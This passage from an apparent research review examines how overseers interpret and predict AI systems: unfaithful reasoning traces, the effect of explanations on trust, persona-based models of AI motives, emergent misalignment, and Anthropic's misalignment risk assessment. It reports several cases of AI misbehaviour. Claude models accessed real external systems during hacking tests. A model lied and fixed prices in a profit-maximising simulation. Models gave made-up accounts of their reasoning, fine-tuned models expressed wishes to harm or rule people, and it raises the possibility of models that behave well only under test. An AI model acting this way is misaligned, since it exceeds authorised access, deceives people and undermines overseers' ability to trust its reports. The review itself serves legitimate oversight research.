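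Reasoning text can mislead in other ways. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open-weight models often kept writing out reasoning after they had internally settled on an answer. A reader would mistake these later steps for part of the decision. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) examined cases where the reasoning text did influence the answer and found that models made up other explanations when asked about it. None of this requires planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that took clearly illogical shortcuts on ordinary problems without mentioning them.

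The hint tests support only limited conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tests work only when the hint changes the model's answer, which happens less often with newer models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can answer the same question differently, and explain its answer differently, from one run to the next, so a single mismatch is weak evidence. An account that leaves out a hint may still be accurate about everything else.

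### Which steps mattered

Even a faithful reasoning text would mislead an overseer who misread it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a reasoning text influenced a later one. They took DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen-3's reasoning about school arithmetic problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write the next part again. If the new sentence meant something different from the original, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

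In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model works out how far he runs. Participants saw the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" and four earlier ones, and had to choose which earlier sentence's removal would have changed it. The correct choice was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model started the next sentence differently. Removing the sentence that repeats the figures from the problem, which is an obvious choice, made no difference, presumably because the figures were still in the problem.

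Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions, with bonuses for high scores. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific background or more experience of AI did no better, and neither did those who took longer. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants agreed on an answer, but this shared answer was right only 40% of the time. On the Qwen-3 questions, participants scored 20.9%, worse than guessing. By the argument from error, shared mistakes like these suggest that participants had the same false idea of how the text works.

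The result is only limited evidence that people misunderstand a model's reasoning, because the test measures what affects the next sentence. The models got all of these easy problems right, and many of the dependencies may have concerned the order or style of the text and made no difference to the answer. A participant who chose the sentence with the figures may have correctly identified what the solution needs, even if that sentence didn't affect the next one.

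Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect on the answer instead. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is

advantage = chance of the same answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model twice wondered whether it had made a mistake. The first time, it suspected the problem's set-up, and its chance of reaching the correct answer did not change. The second time, it suspected the position of one point and found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences expressing doubt look equally important. Such turning points are rare; in one small model, under 2% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. A logically necessary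 step may not change the chance if the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway.

Du and colleagues asked other AI models to pick out the important steps from the text. The best did better than chance, but scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. A model trained specifically for the task reached about half of that maximum on reasoning that led to wrong answers, but only 10 to 20% of it on reasoning that led to right ones. This suggests that Levy's participants did badly partly because the text does not contain the information. However, Du and colleagues did not test human readers, and AI judges trained on human writing may bring human expectations to the text.

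### The confidence that an explanation inspires

Readers also use an explanation to judge whether the answer is right. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but users do not normally see these probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues compared them with the confidence that people formed from reading the model's explanations. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUROC scores between 0.75 and 0.78. People's confidence scored 0.59 or 0.60, a little better than guessing. So the models had useful information about which answers were doubtful that their explanations did not convey.

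In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The longest were typically about 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Long explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors (0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the shortest, not a reliable difference). Detail may be a reasonable sign of knowledge in a human speaker, because it is hard to produce without knowing the subject, but a language model can produce it just as easily when it is wrong.

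People were less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's own confidence, people's judgements were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues studied reasoning text as well as explanations. They gave high-school graduates eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. The problems were meant to be too hard for participants to check. Each group had 25 people.

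| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |

Palod and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is correct. People who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. The argument written afterwards raised acceptance of both, but by only four points for wrong answers, well within the noise for groups of this size. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer had the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, at 46.9%.

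In the same study, participants accepted more answers but judged them less accurately when they said the reasoning text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87% of these answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they said the text had not helped. They found the reasoning text helpful in 56.5% of cases and the argument written afterwards helpful in 83%, although a different model had written that argument. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also found that readers rated DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning as harder to interpret than a summary or a later explanation of it. People seem to judge an account of an AI's reasoning by how easily they can follow it, as we would expect if they replay the argument.

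### Predicting answers to altered questions

An unfaithful explanation might still help an overseer predict what the system will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed a test of this called counterfactual simulatability. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then predicts the model's answer to a different question or says she cannot tell. A good explanation should let her make predictions about many new questions, and those predictions should be right.

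Choosing the new questions is difficult. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from this earlier work, in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. People may also predict well without an explanation, by assuming that the model will repeat its answer. More recent studies, such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), therefore measure how accurately people predict with and without the explanation, and count only the difference.

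*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared 28 people's predictions of GPT-4's behavior with and without its explanations, using yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, though some of that increase may have come from considering the question a second time. On questions that altered a background assumption, participants did worse than a coin toss both without explanations (36%) and with them (40%).

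Participants' notes suggest that explanations helped when they contained a criterion that applied directly to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant inferred that the model would say few pupils are guaranteed a lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail drew people away from a correct first guess. One participant, for example, read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

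AI judges gained far more from explanations than people did in the same study, about 15 percentage points for a stronger judge and 30 for a weaker one. But the judges could decline to guess, so part of the gain may have come from guessing more often once they had an explanation.

Mayne and colleagues found clearer benefits, also with AI models as the predictors. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, short descriptions of people and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease. They then changed one or two details, such as the patient's age, by switching to a similar case from the same data. Five AI models, including some of the 18, predicted the new answers. Explanations improved their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Since there is less room for improvement when predictions are already good, the researchers also calculated

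normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of between 11% and 36.5%.

Averaged over models, the gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that, with equal numbers, it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong for between 6% and 15% of explanations.

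These gains are probably larger than those of Hong and Roth's participants partly because the questions were simpler in form. A few listed details determined each answer, so an explanation that named the important ones gave the predictor a rule to apply. General-knowledge questions seldom work like that. AI predictors may also be better than people at applying such a rule, and the experiment is only indirect evidence about overseers until someone repeats it with human readers.

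Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as GPT-5 or Gemma 3, that had given the same answer. These outside explanations worked nearly as well. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, the largest difference among the five model families. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, and they are probably right, since it is consistent across families. But a plausible explanation from a model with no access to how the answer was produced still provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

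### People's explanations of themselves

Human explanations have a similar weakness. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often cannot observe why they made a choice, and instead infer a plausible cause. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders' guesses about what would influence people in such experiments closely matched the participants' own explanations, so the participants seemed to be using the same common theory of behaviour as everybody else.

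The model's description of carrying the one was also the account an outsider would have given. The reviewer's mistake might be to trust anyone's explanation of their reasoning, or it might be to trust an AI's explanations as if they were a person's, which mostly deserve trust.

To test whether readers go wrong by projecting human reasoning onto AI systems or by trusting explanations in general, researchers could have people and AI systems answer and explain the same questions, then ask readers to predict how each would answer altered versions. If the explanations helped readers predict people but not AI systems, the problem would be projection. If they helped with neither, the problem would be trust in explanations generally. None of the studies above made this comparison.

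Trusting an explanation too much leads to a false belief about causes, whether the explanation comes from a person or an AI. With people, the false belief often does little damage to prediction, because the speaker and listener are similar. A shopper may say she chose a pair of stockings for the fabric when the choice really depended on position. If the stockings differ, she will probably still prefer the better fabric, as the listener would. A person who says she carried the one when adding probably did, because most people learn to add that way. When a language model gives the same explanation, it describes how people add, so a reader who repeats the steps in her head learns about her own arithmetic rather than the model's.

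An agent's account of what it did is easier to check than its account of why. If the agent says it searched the program and changed each match, the reviewer can compare that with the record of commands kept by ordinary software. If the agent adds that it skipped a folder because it thought the files there were out of date, the record can confirm that it skipped the folder but not that this was the reason.

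## Predicting an AI's motives and choices

The reviewer can see from the record of commands that the agent skipped a folder, but she has to guess why. Before the database job starts, she also has to guess whether the agent will ask about the odd customer records, drop them or make up values. Both guesses depend on what she thinks the agent is trying to do. Dennett's intentional stance is a general strategy for making such guesses about anything that behaves like a rational agent, whatever it is made of.

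### From beliefs and goals to an act

The observer starts with what the system ought to believe, given what it could perceive, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She then assumes it is rational and predicts that it will do whatever would best achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. For a coding agent, the best guide to its beliefs is its context and the best guide to its goals is its instructions, though it may also have tendencies from training that aren't in its instructions.

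Suppose the reviewer assumes that a correct database is worth 10 points to the agent. Asking the client always produces the right values, but the delay loses it 2 points. If the agent thinks its made-up values have a probability p of being right, making them up is worth 10p and asking is worth 8, so a rational agent will ask whenever p is below 0.8. But if the agent's only goal is to pass an automatic check for empty fields, it will make up the values whatever p is, because they pass the check and save time.

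An agent that makes up values could be careful but overconfident, or indifferent to whether the values are right. To tell which, a reviewer needs evidence of its beliefs or goals beyond the act. Chess is an easy case for the intentional stance because the goal is public and both players can see the whole board. Even there, an observer has to be able to find the best move in order to predict it. Someone playing a much stronger program can predict that she will lose, but not which moves the program will make.

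Anthropic faced this problem in 2026 after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such incidents, all during tests of hacking ability. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The intrusions would be much more worrying if Claude had realised that the systems were real and carried on than if it believed it was attacking a practice target. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals (goals that a system's developers did not intend) did, and later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted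 that the company could have handled its letter to Congress better.

### Playing against a language model

In some economic games, a player's choice depends on how rational she thinks her opponents are. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play one of these. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. The player closest to the target, which is two thirds of the average, wins £3, and players who tie share the prize. The target can never exceed 67, so nobody has a reason to choose a higher number. If nobody does, the target cannot exceed 44, and so on down to zero. Players who follow this reasoning to the end, and expect the others to do the same, will all choose zero, but in practice most people stop well before that.

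Each student played this game against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. They chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models, and the number of students who chose zero rose from three to eleven. Six of the eleven said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing zero so that everyone would share the prize. This second reason is odd, since the players would share the prize whenever they all chose the same number.

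Barak and Costa-Gomes had given GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 almost the same instructions as the students, and both models chose 50. The students who expected the models to choose 0 were badly wrong, but they won anyway, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. If the third player chooses 0, for example, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The choice that would have hit the target exactly is about 29, which was the students' average choice against people. These students would have predicted the models better by treating them as ordinary students, but the prize gave them no reason to find this out.

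The evidence that students expected more rationality from the models is also weaker than the averages suggest. Students always played against the models last, so some may have chosen lower numbers because they understood the game better by then. In three of the four sessions, students had already practised on other versions before they played the comparable game against people. In those sessions the averages differed by only four points, which could easily be chance, and the increase in choices of zero (from 5.6% to 16.7%) was not quite statistically reliable.

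Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that the best strategic reasoners were especially likely to choose zero against the models. They describe this group as 12 students in one part of the paper and 17 in another, so the exact rate is uncertain. Some difference is unsurprising, because a student who cannot work out that rational players would choose zero cannot predict that a model will do so. Observers who use the intentional stance face the same limit whenever the system may reason better than they do.

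Current models can work out the same argument, but whether they would choose zero depends on what they predict their opponents will choose. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, measured how language models played rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, but not how people expected them to play. The models showed some human habits, such as switching strategy depending on the last result and cooperating more when the players might meet again, so someone who expected them to play like people would have been partly right. But the models applied these habits more rigidly than people do and responded less to changes in the game.

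### Expected moral choices

People may expect a machine to make different moral choices from a person. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues gave participants a dilemma in which either a human or a robot could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants expected the sacrifice more from the robot than from the human, and blamed the robot more if it did not make it. These expectations were more about what the robot ought to do than what it would do, and because the robot was imaginary, they could not be compared with real behaviour. Real language models may lean the other way. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues reported in 2025 that the models they tested favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did.

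An experiment by He and colleagues, which used small sums of money, is more informative because it measured the AI's choices as well as people's predictions of them. GPT-4o was more generous than people when sharing tokens but far less cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma, while participants expected it to behave much like a person in both. Thinking of GPT-4o as kind would have improved their predictions about sharing but worsened those about the dilemma, and thinking of it as a calculating machine would have done the reverse. An overseer who relies on one general impression of an AI's character can likewise predict its behavior well in one situation and badly in another.

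### What to assume about an AI's motives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued in a series of essays in 2008 that human intuitions about motives are unreliable for anything that did not come about as humans did. In one of them, *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, he described how some biologists had expected animals to evolve to restrain their breeding if natural selection favoured groups that did not exhaust their food supply. When Michael Wade selected groups of flour beetles for small populations, the beetles instead evolved to eat one another's eggs and larvae. Yudkowsky thought the biologists had looked for a solution they would have liked themselves, so cannibalism did not occur to them.

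This mistake affects the last step of the intentional stance, so an observer can make it even if she has identified the agent's goal correctly. A reviewer may know that the agent is trying to make every test pass, but think only of methods she finds acceptable, such as fixing the program, and overlook that the agent could delete the tests.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, applies a similar view to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. The paper argues that such an AI would very probably be goal-oriented and very probably pursue the wrong goals. This view keeps the intentional stance's assumption that the AI is rational but drops the assumption that its goals will be ones people would choose.

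In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that people can often predict current AI assistants in the way they predict other people. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a language model has to represent what each of them wants and believes. It therefore learns from its training text to simulate many kinds of characters, or personas. Later training selects and refines one of these, the helpful Assistant. On this view, an overseer should be wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the language model itself, but can attribute them to the Assistant much as a reader does to a character in a novel. For example, Marks and colleagues reason that if Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will also prefer not to be retrained to answer them.

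Some of their evidence comes from behaviour that developers had no reason to train. For example, a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Other evidence comes from features inside the models that respond to flattery or sarcasm by people in the training text. Strengthening these features makes the Assistant flattering or sarcastic too. If Marks and colleagues are right, the similarity condition could hold roughly for the Assistant's motives even though a neural network works very differently from a brain.

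Mistakes that no person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, are harder to explain with the model. Marks and colleagues compare them to an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so gives a knowledgeable character the wrong figure. The character's intentions remain human-like, but the author can't carry them out. This explanation is plausible, but it makes failures easy to explain away. Stich and Nichols made the same complaint about simulation theorists who blamed failed predictions on incorrect inputs. An overseer would need to know in advance which acts will reflect the character and which will reflect the author's limits.

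Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of a system's goal-directed behaviour. At one extreme, the language model could have alien goals and play the Assistant only while this served them. At the other, it could be more like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals itself. They describe an experiment in which a user's message promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task it likes if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails. Asked to continue the user's message rather than reply to it, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such messages, the version without Assistant training typically gave the two about equal chances. Knowing the Assistant's preferences would have helped an observer predict which side the model favoured, but not that those preferences would affect how it continued the user's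 message.

They expect that much heavier training on tasks could make assistants less like characters. Such training grew substantially during 2025, but they had not noticed their model's predictions getting worse that year.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn of the opposite error, which is denying that a system has an ability because it does not exercise it as a human would. People may take a failure as proof that the ability is missing when something else caused the failure, or dismiss a success because the system's method was unlike a person's. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds without carrying, but anyone who concluded that it cannot really add would wrongly expect it to fail at the next sum.

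Their argument is about cognitive abilities, but it extends to motives. A reviewer can predict that a model will lie without believing that it has feelings. Marks and colleagues mention a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. To predict this, the reviewer only has to suppose that the model picks actions that raise profits, and remember that lying is sometimes one of them. She may miss it if she thinks that a program without feelings cannot want anything and so has no reason to lie.

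### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is a useful test of these views because its result was unexpected. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered ordinary programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. Some of these answers expressed a wish to harm people or rule over them.

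Owain Evans, one of the paper's authors, said that before publication the team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This suggests that few of them would have predicted the real results, though a rating of surprise is weaker evidence than a forecast because it doesn't show what they would have predicted instead.

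Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what sort of character would write such code. Suppose the model starts with a 98% chance that the Assistant is careful and a 2% chance that it is malicious. A careful programmer slips a serious flaw into the code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 60% of the time. After one flawed example, the chance that the Assistant is malicious is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.0098), or 55%. After two, it is 99%. Now suppose the user asked for insecure code, which a careful programmer and a malicious one would both provide 90% of the time. The examples are then no evidence about the Assistant's character, so the chance stays at 2%. Real training is less tidy, and Marks and colleagues think treating it purely as updating on evidence is probably too strong. But experiments have found the pattern the example suggests. When researchers change the training prompts to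 request the same insecure code, the model does not become broadly misaligned.

This explanation came a year after the result and could have fitted other results nearly as well. For instance, someone who writes insecure code might be careless, and a careless Assistant would make mistakes everywhere but would not want to rule anyone. Evidence from inside the models makes the persona account more convincing. In a 2025 study that Marks and colleagues describe, Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled the misaligned behaviour. The feature was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters.

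Thinking about how villains behave doesn't tell an overseer where emergent misalignment will appear. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe it as broad but uneven across questions. They used the model's internal activity on each question, measured before the narrow training began, to partly predict which questions would produce misaligned answers. Such measurements would give overseers information they couldn't get by imagining themselves as the Assistant.

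The surprise supports Yudkowsky's warning that people will not foresee the motives that training produces. However, the motives in this case were those of a stock villain rather than alien ones, as we would expect from Marks and colleagues' account.

### A wrong goal or no consistent goal

The villainous model gave hostile answers only some of the time, and a system that misbehaves inconsistently may not be pursuing a goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of AI models' failure is consistent. They ran models many times on the same question, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

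error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. The researchers use "incoherence" to mean variance's share of the total error. Incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

Suppose two coding agents each fail 40% of the tests of their code over many runs. Agent A fails the same four tests out of ten every time, while agent B fails each of the ten tests in 40% of its runs. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives these averages:

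| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Bias² | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.60 |

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

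More capable models were not reliably more coherent. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger versions reduced bias (systematic error) faster than variance (inconsistent error), so they may have learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex work, the failure will more often resemble an industrial accident than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

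Their measurements support the claim that failures become less predictable as tasks get longer, but they are weaker evidence about goals. Agent A could fail the same four tests because it doesn't know a programming rule, and its error-incoherence would be zero even though it had no wrong goal. An agent with a stable wrong goal could produce varied results. If its goal were only to finish the database job quickly, it might drop the odd records on one run and make up values on the next, and a measure based on the finished database would count much of the difference as variance.

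The choice of tasks also matters, because Hägele and colleagues believe that none of the tasks involved a meaningful mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They worry that consistent error would come to dominate as models improve if there were such a mismatch. The models they tested are also from 2025, and newer ones can work coherently for much longer.

The distinction affects how much an overseer should read into a single act. Under the intentional stance, an overseer predicts the act that best serves the agent's goal, which helps little when the agent does something different each time. If the reviewer ran the database job ten times on copies of the data and the agent made up values in all ten, a goal might explain this stable tendency. If it made them up in only three, she would do better to treat this as a 30% risk than to look for a motive. With a live database,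 she gets only one attempt because she may not be able to undo what the agent has done.

### Expert judgement of an AI developer's models

Safety evaluators have to judge an AI's motives when much more is at stake. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

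Only some of the report's eight main claims are about what the models are inclined to do. Others are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that safeguards would probably prevent harm. The claim closest to a judgement of motive is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally and that Anthropic has not discovered. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of how they behave.

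Anthropic considers each of these four reasons enough to make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that could tell when it was being tested might behave well only then, which would weaken the evidence from behavioural tests and perhaps from earlier models. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models' abilities and inclinations will change suddenly as they grow. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

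METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They put less weight on the safeguards and on Anthropic's efforts to train good behaviour, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher.

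The reviewers describe this assessment as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they did not test the models for it. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, which made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. For its March review of an earlier Anthropic report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, preliminary results from unreleased tests, and other evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

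The reviewers could therefore judge the risk without knowing what the models would choose to do, because a model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its goals. That reasoning becomes weaker as models become more capable, even if their motives stay the same.

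## What improves overseers' predictions

Overseers go wrong at different steps. They may start from a bad assumption, never find out that the system failed, or trust an explanation that is less useful than it sounds. Remedies also act on different steps. Each should be judged by whether it helps people predict the system better or make better decisions about when to rely on it, rather than by whether they feel better informed, because that feeling is often misleading.

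### First impressions

Developers can change how they present a system before anyone uses it. Calling an AI a "black box" made people in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment less likely to use it for everything, but specific facts may be more useful than a change of tone. A sentence about a robot's senses seemed to help Thellman and Ziemke's participants predict it, though not reliably. The equivalent for the coding agent would be a line listing the folders it can read and stating that it keeps nothing from yesterday's session. This would correct the reviewer's beliefs about what the agent knows, but it would not help her predict how often the agent fails or on which tasks.

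### Practice with feedback

To learn how often a system fails, people have to find out when it was wrong. Thellman and Ziemke's participants improved mostly after a single observation of the robot, but ordinary use often doesn't correct people in this way. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations with chatbots and found that in 79% of the AI's failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of these users may have noticed the failure and left, so the share that went unnoticed is probably below 79%. When Potts and Sudhof replaced the original answers with those of three newer models, failures became much rarer, but the vast majority were still invisible in this sense. A user who misses a failure will remember it as a success, so her opinion of the system may improve when it should get worse.

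*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of feedback in 74 earlier studies of people working with AI. Synergy is how much better the person and the AI did together than the better of the two did alone. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten studies had conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The table gives average synergy in standard deviations (Hedges' g), with 95% intervals.

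| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Studies with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

The clearest result is that people who saw explanations but never learned the right answers did worse with the AI than the person or the AI, whichever was better, would have done alone. With feedback the estimate is positive, but its interval includes zero and it rests on only 24 of the 370 effects analysed. No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. The pattern still makes sense, because an explanation gives people a clue about whether an answer is right, but they need to see outcomes to learn how reliable that clue is.

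Berger and colleagues also point to older research on decisions under uncertainty. People who experience a task repeatedly make choices close to what probability theory recommends, while people who only read a description of the same task do not. If this holds for AI systems, the reviewer would learn more from looking through twenty of the agent's jobs with known results than from reading a page about its abilities.

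### Teaching people where a system fails

An overseer who learns about a system only by using it has to wait for it to fail, and some of those failures will be serious. Onboarding, the training people get before they start using a system, can include examples chosen to reveal its weak spots. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried this in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, using questions about Wikipedia passages. Participants could answer a question themselves or let an AI answer it. The researchers built the AI to be always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others.

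Fifty people worked through nine teaching examples, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after each one, and wrote down a lesson about when to rely on the AI. They then answered 15 test questions without seeing the AI's answers. Another 50 people had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The groups scored almost the same, 58.2 and 57.6 on a 100-point scale of overlap with the correct answer. Teaching may still have helped, because the untaught group had more information during the test.

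Only 25 of the 50 taught participants wrote down the right lessons. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, for example that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good only at questions about a narrower group, such as musicians. Those with the right lessons scored 62.8 and the rest 53.5. That gap overstates the benefit of a good lesson, because people who work out the right rule are probably also more careful when they answer questions.

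In a later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar, Lee and colleagues gave people the rules. Their program looks for groups of similar cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little, and a language model then describes each group, for example as uncongested highways at night. A learner tries one case from a group, finds out whether she and the AI were right, and then reads the description and advice on whether to use the AI for that group. The researchers tested this method on spotting traffic lights in blurred road photographs and on answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

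| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, advice shown during the test instead | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Onboarding improved accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, about half a standard deviation (d = 0.55, calculated from the reported test statistic). This gain was on top of any benefit from a good written description of the AI, because everyone who worked with the AI, including the group without onboarding, had first read a card about it. The card gave the AI's overall accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of image, such as 62% on images with one to four traffic lights and 90% on those with more than five.

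It is less clear which part of the onboarding helped. Another group practised with feedback on examples chosen by a different program and never saw the written rules. They scored 80.4%, not reliably different from the scores with full onboarding or with none. Practice alone may have produced much of the gain.

On the exam questions, onboarding made no difference. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why. They first asked whether language models have failure patterns worth teaching, and proposed two measures of a pattern's value:

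coverage = failures that fit the pattern / all failures

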